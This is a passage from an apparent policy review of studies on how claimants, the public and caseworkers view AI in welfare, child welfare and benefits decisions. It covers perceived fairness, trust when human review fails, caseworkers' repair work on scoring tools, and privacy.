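Non-claimants seem to be bad at imagining what they would think if they were on benefits. In the US, they overestimated by 6.4 points how willing claimants were to let the AI decide. In the UK, they still overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though they earned 3p for every guess within 5 points of the true average. These errors are nearly as large as the gaps between the two groups, so non-claimants seem to have assumed that claimants thought much as they did. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing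 a claimant did not noticeably improve their guesses.

Dong and colleagues found in all three studies that non-claimants misjudge claimants. This finding is much more secure than their conclusion that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse, for which the evidence is mixed. British claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. But American claimants were off by 4.8 points in the first study, which is not clearly less than the non-claimants' error. In the third study they judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well, but underestimated the importance of accuracy by 8 points, about as large an error as any the non-claimants made.

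Claimants' preferences alone shouldn't settle the matter, since taxpayers pay for the benefits and the staff, and the law defines who is entitled. But only claimants lose income when the AI wrongly refuses a claim, and an average of the whole public's preferences doesn't show that.

The two studies that compared AI with officials date from 2022, before most people had used a language model. Views may have changed since, but we can't tell from the 2024 study because both options in it were AI.

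### Perceived fairness

People may object less to software if a person makes the final decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied this at Delft University of Technology in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using software that looks for illegal holiday rentals. It works similarly to welfare software, flagging people whom a public body may then penalise.

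Researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Nineteen judged how capable the system was by whether a person took part, and eight expected officials to correct the AI's mistakes. Only three wanted to know what people had done while building the system. Twenty cared about the basis for the decision, and many wanted to know which rule they had broken.

In the experiment that followed, 223 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a city. In half the versions, an AI decided alone and the city sent the property owner a warning letter. In the other half, the AI flagged a property and a civil servant evaluated the result and decided. Participants rated the decision-maker on a scale from −3 to 3.

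The civil servant made a large difference to the ratings. Whether a civil servant decided accounted for roughly 32% of the variation in ratings of ability, 24% in integrity and 18% in benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the owner. Fairness ratings were about 1.25 points higher with the civil servant. The average benevolence rating was still negative in both cases, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

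Two earlier studies found no significant effect on perceived fairness when a person only supervised the software. Yurrita and colleagues think their result differed partly because the civil servant in their study clearly made the decision. If they are right, people care, as Wagner and the regulators do, about what the human does and not only whether one is involved.

But participants could not check the civil servant's work. They read that this person used judgement, and an agency could write the same about both the careful and the careless reviewer in the worked example, since both look at every flag. Claimants who read that description would presumably rate the two as equally fair. The experiment measured perceived fairness, a person's judgement of how an organisation treats people, and not whether any owner deserved a warning.

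People's views of the rule also affected their ratings. Those who agreed with the city's rental policy rated the decision-maker's integrity somewhat higher. Similarly, a claimant who thinks the savings limit is too low may call a correct refusal unfair, however good the review is.

Perceived fairness matters because people who expect unfair treatment may not apply, or may not send the payslip that would clear them. An agency should want claimants to trust its reviews because the reviews are good, so it has to measure both trust and quality.

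### Reading that staff cannot correct the AI

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to learning that human review has stopped working. They recruited 1,198 people in the UK, who each read one text about welfare benefits, one about tax and one about bail. The researchers randomly chose which version of each text a person saw.

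One welfare text described officials who take four to six weeks and are sometimes inconsistent. The others described an AI that takes days, treats everyone alike and saves money. Three of those added a warning. In the first, the agency had laid off so many officials that the rest could "barely review or correct the AI's decisions". In the second, staff officially approved every decision, mostly without real review, and appeals went to the AI first. In the third, nobody knew what criteria the AI used.

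After each text, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that they and the country were losing control over important decisions. The table shows the average ratings for welfare on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Welfare text | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide | 2.97 | 4.24 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.64 | 4.47 |
| AI, staff can barely correct it | 2.73 | 5.44 |
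| AI, staff approve without real review | 2.77 | 5.38 |
| AI, criteria unknown | 2.57 | 5.58 |

All three warnings increased the sense of losing control by more than a point compared with decisions by officials. They affected trust less. Each warning significantly reduced trust across the three policy areas combined, but for welfare alone only the warning about unknown criteria did. In welfare, trust was 0.24 lower after people read that staff could barely correct the AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

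Part of the effect on control comes from the wording. The text about staff who could barely correct the AI also said the agency was at the AI's mercy, so participants who then agreed that the country was losing control were close to repeating what they had just read. The answers also concern government in general, not how participants would feel about decisions on their own claims.

The second and third rows are the most useful to compare because both texts could describe the same agency. Trust was 0.91 points lower when people also learned that staff could hardly correct the AI. An agency could therefore gain trust by advertising fast decisions and not mentioning that its reviewers are overworked, without making any decision more correct.

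Participants in the study by Wuttke and colleagues trusted government more when using AI brought advantages, while Dong and colleagues found a slight preference for officials. The results probably differ because the texts used by Wuttke and colleagues described a much faster and more consistent AI with no extra wrongful refusals. Wuttke and colleagues sampled the general public and did not separate claimants from everyone else.

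### What applicants want from a person

Ratings don't show what people hope to get from human contact. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten Americans who had dealt with SNAP and been refused at least once. They also had the interviewees try a chatbot that explained the rules. Nine of the ten had a university or professional degree, and all came from one online forum, so they can't represent applicants in general.

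One applicant wanted to see a caseworker in person because a caseworker listens, although an official decides the claim either way. Another feared that an AI would enforce the rules more strictly, but thought a chatbot might be easier to talk to because people would feel less watched. A third said a caseworker had falsely recorded earnings of tens of thousands of dollars, and expected software to be more neutral.

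Human contact can therefore ease the shame Wolff describes or cause it, depending on the caseworker. Several applicants would have liked software for routine questions and a person for complicated circumstances. Half of them also accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, so a claimant's confidence in a tool is no better evidence of its accuracy than a caseworker's is.

Advocates see many more cases than one applicant does. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) describe interviews with 52 advocates at 32 American nonprofits, which together help more than 8,000 people a year with disability benefits. The advocates, who don't decide claims themselves, reported that benefits had become harder to get in 2025. According to DREDF, a disability rights organisation, they also reported spending a great deal of effort just getting basic information from the Social Security Administration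 (SSA).

Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026) reports that the researchers want the SSA to hire enough staff to offer an office appointment within 30 days, instead of relying on automation to replace workers. They also want alternatives to its AI phone system. The SSA replied that it serves people online, by phone or in an office, as they prefer.

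Advocates mostly meet people who are having trouble, so their accounts can't show how often things go wrong. Waiting times would be better evidence, but the SSA removed its figures for phone waits and disability claims from its website in June 2025.

### How caseworkers repair a score

Caseworkers do some of their most important work before the software produces a result. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes two years of fieldwork at a private agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin, where Devansh Saxena observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The tools are now old, but how staff dealt with them is still instructive.

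One tool began as a 104-item questionnaire to help staff discuss a foster child's needs. The state then used the answers to calculate what care the child should receive, what kind of foster home was suitable and how much to pay the foster parents. The payment soon became the most important of these results. Good foster homes were scarce and the basic rate was low, so caseworkers exaggerated children's problems to stop placements from collapsing. Some foster parents pressed caseworkers to match the payment they had received for their previous child. If a child's behaviour improved, the payment was cut after the next assessment, which penalised foster parents for doing well.

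Staff also corrected for things the tool could not take into account. It used only information from the previous 30 days, but one child had a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop work to provide care, so staff raised the scores in advance. At other times the tool recommended a residential centre that had no places, and staff changed the scores to fit a home that did.

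Saxena and Guha call this repair work, the extra labour of making a system function for the people it is meant to serve. A director at the agency said staff interpret the tool as they would any policy and "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people".

An override rate doesn't count repair work, such as changing the inputs until the software gives the answer the caseworker wants. A caseworker who does this can accept every output, and an auditor who sees only that agreement might conclude that she was rubber-stamping. In benefits, an official could do the same by choosing whichever menu option gives an unusual household the right amount.

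But these repairs meant that the agency's data no longer reflected the children's needs. Because of exaggerated scores, the agency sent some children to therapy they didn't need. Anyone who trained a new model on that data would build the caseworkers' workarounds into it. Purpose limitation would have helped here too, because staff had far less reason to distort the answers before the state tied money to them.

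Saxena and Guha add that caseworkers had to use tools that reduced their discretion and answer for the results when a family did badly. By Wagner's standard, they had more liability than control. This also gave them a reason to edit scores quietly instead of openly objecting to the tool.

Staff much preferred a second tool, which the agency had designed around its own approach to childhood trauma. A team worked together to score seven aspects of a child's situation and watch how they changed, with training and experienced colleagues to help. The tool did not recommend a decision. Saxena and Guha say it led to better outcomes, but their evidence is what staff told them. They had no comparison group, and unlike the researchers in the Colorado child protection trial, they did not check what later happened to the children. They also did not interview any families, who might have seen both the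 repairs and the preferred tool differently.

### Recent evidence from benefits staff

Studies from 2025 or 2026 that look as closely at officials who decide benefit claims are hard to find. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a review for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, comes near. It describes workers who have to correct AI's mistakes while their managers expect them to get more done. It cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said AI had made their job harder or added to their workload in at least one way. The survey was not specific to benefits staff, and a tool that adds work in one way can still reduce the total.

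By contrast, Federal News Network's *Empowering public service* (2026) reports that all 500 American social service workers in a survey expected efficiency at work to improve in 2026. The credit-reporting company Equifax, which sells data to benefits agencies, ran the survey. Unanimous answers are rare in a survey of this size, so the wording or the choice of participants may have encouraged that answer. The workers were also making a forecast, so the survey doesn't show whether work became more efficient.

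Staff opinions of a tool need checking. Officials who tried Magesh and colleagues' question-drafting software liked it, although it made their work neither better nor faster. Staff can reliably report that a tool is pleasant to use or creates extra work, but they can't easily tell whether it makes their decisions more correct, because they seldom find out which ones were wrong.

Some of the work caseworkers do may go unnoticed until they stop doing it. Axios reports that stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks will apply to Medicaid and SNAP in 2027, and that some states are giving part of the extra work to AI instead of government staff. An eligible person can lose benefits over a small mismatch between the incomes on two forms. An experienced caseworker might recognise the mismatch and fix it without telling anyone, so a state that counted only caseworkers' official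 tasks would underestimate what it lost by replacing them.

### Privacy preferences

There is much less evidence about how much privacy claimants would give up for a correct decision. Dong and colleagues offered people speed and accuracy but didn't tell them what data the AI would use. Wuttke and colleagues mentioned data only in their text about unknown criteria, so they can't separate concerns about privacy from concerns about secrecy.

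In the Delft study, nine of the 21 interviewees judged the decision-maker's integrity partly by where the data came from, and one questioned whether a city should use camera footage recorded for another purpose. In the experiment, half the participants read about an AI that used a public register, and half about one that used footage from doorbell or street cameras. The two groups' ratings of integrity did not differ significantly. Tentative evidence suggested that people preferred clear rules to probabilities only when the data came from the register, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance. People may mind cameras less than the interviews suggest, or they may mind them without thinking the decision-maker has less integrity.

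The SNAP applicants had mixed feelings about sharing personal information with a chatbot. One would hesitate to give it her case number, although she regularly emailed the same kind of information to caseworkers, which may be no safer. Another would accept some risk of a leak in return for accurate information, and trusted a local food bank or university more than the government with the data. Jo and colleagues also point out that a chatbot could collect more personal information because people who feel less judged by it may tell it more.

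Researchers could easily adapt the method of Dong and colleagues to fill this gap. They could ask claimants whether they would rather send one payslip and wait another week, let the agency check a single balance with their bank, or hand over three months of statements for an immediate answer. They should also ask people who have been through a review, because those who have never had to explain their bank statements to an official may not know how much they would mind.
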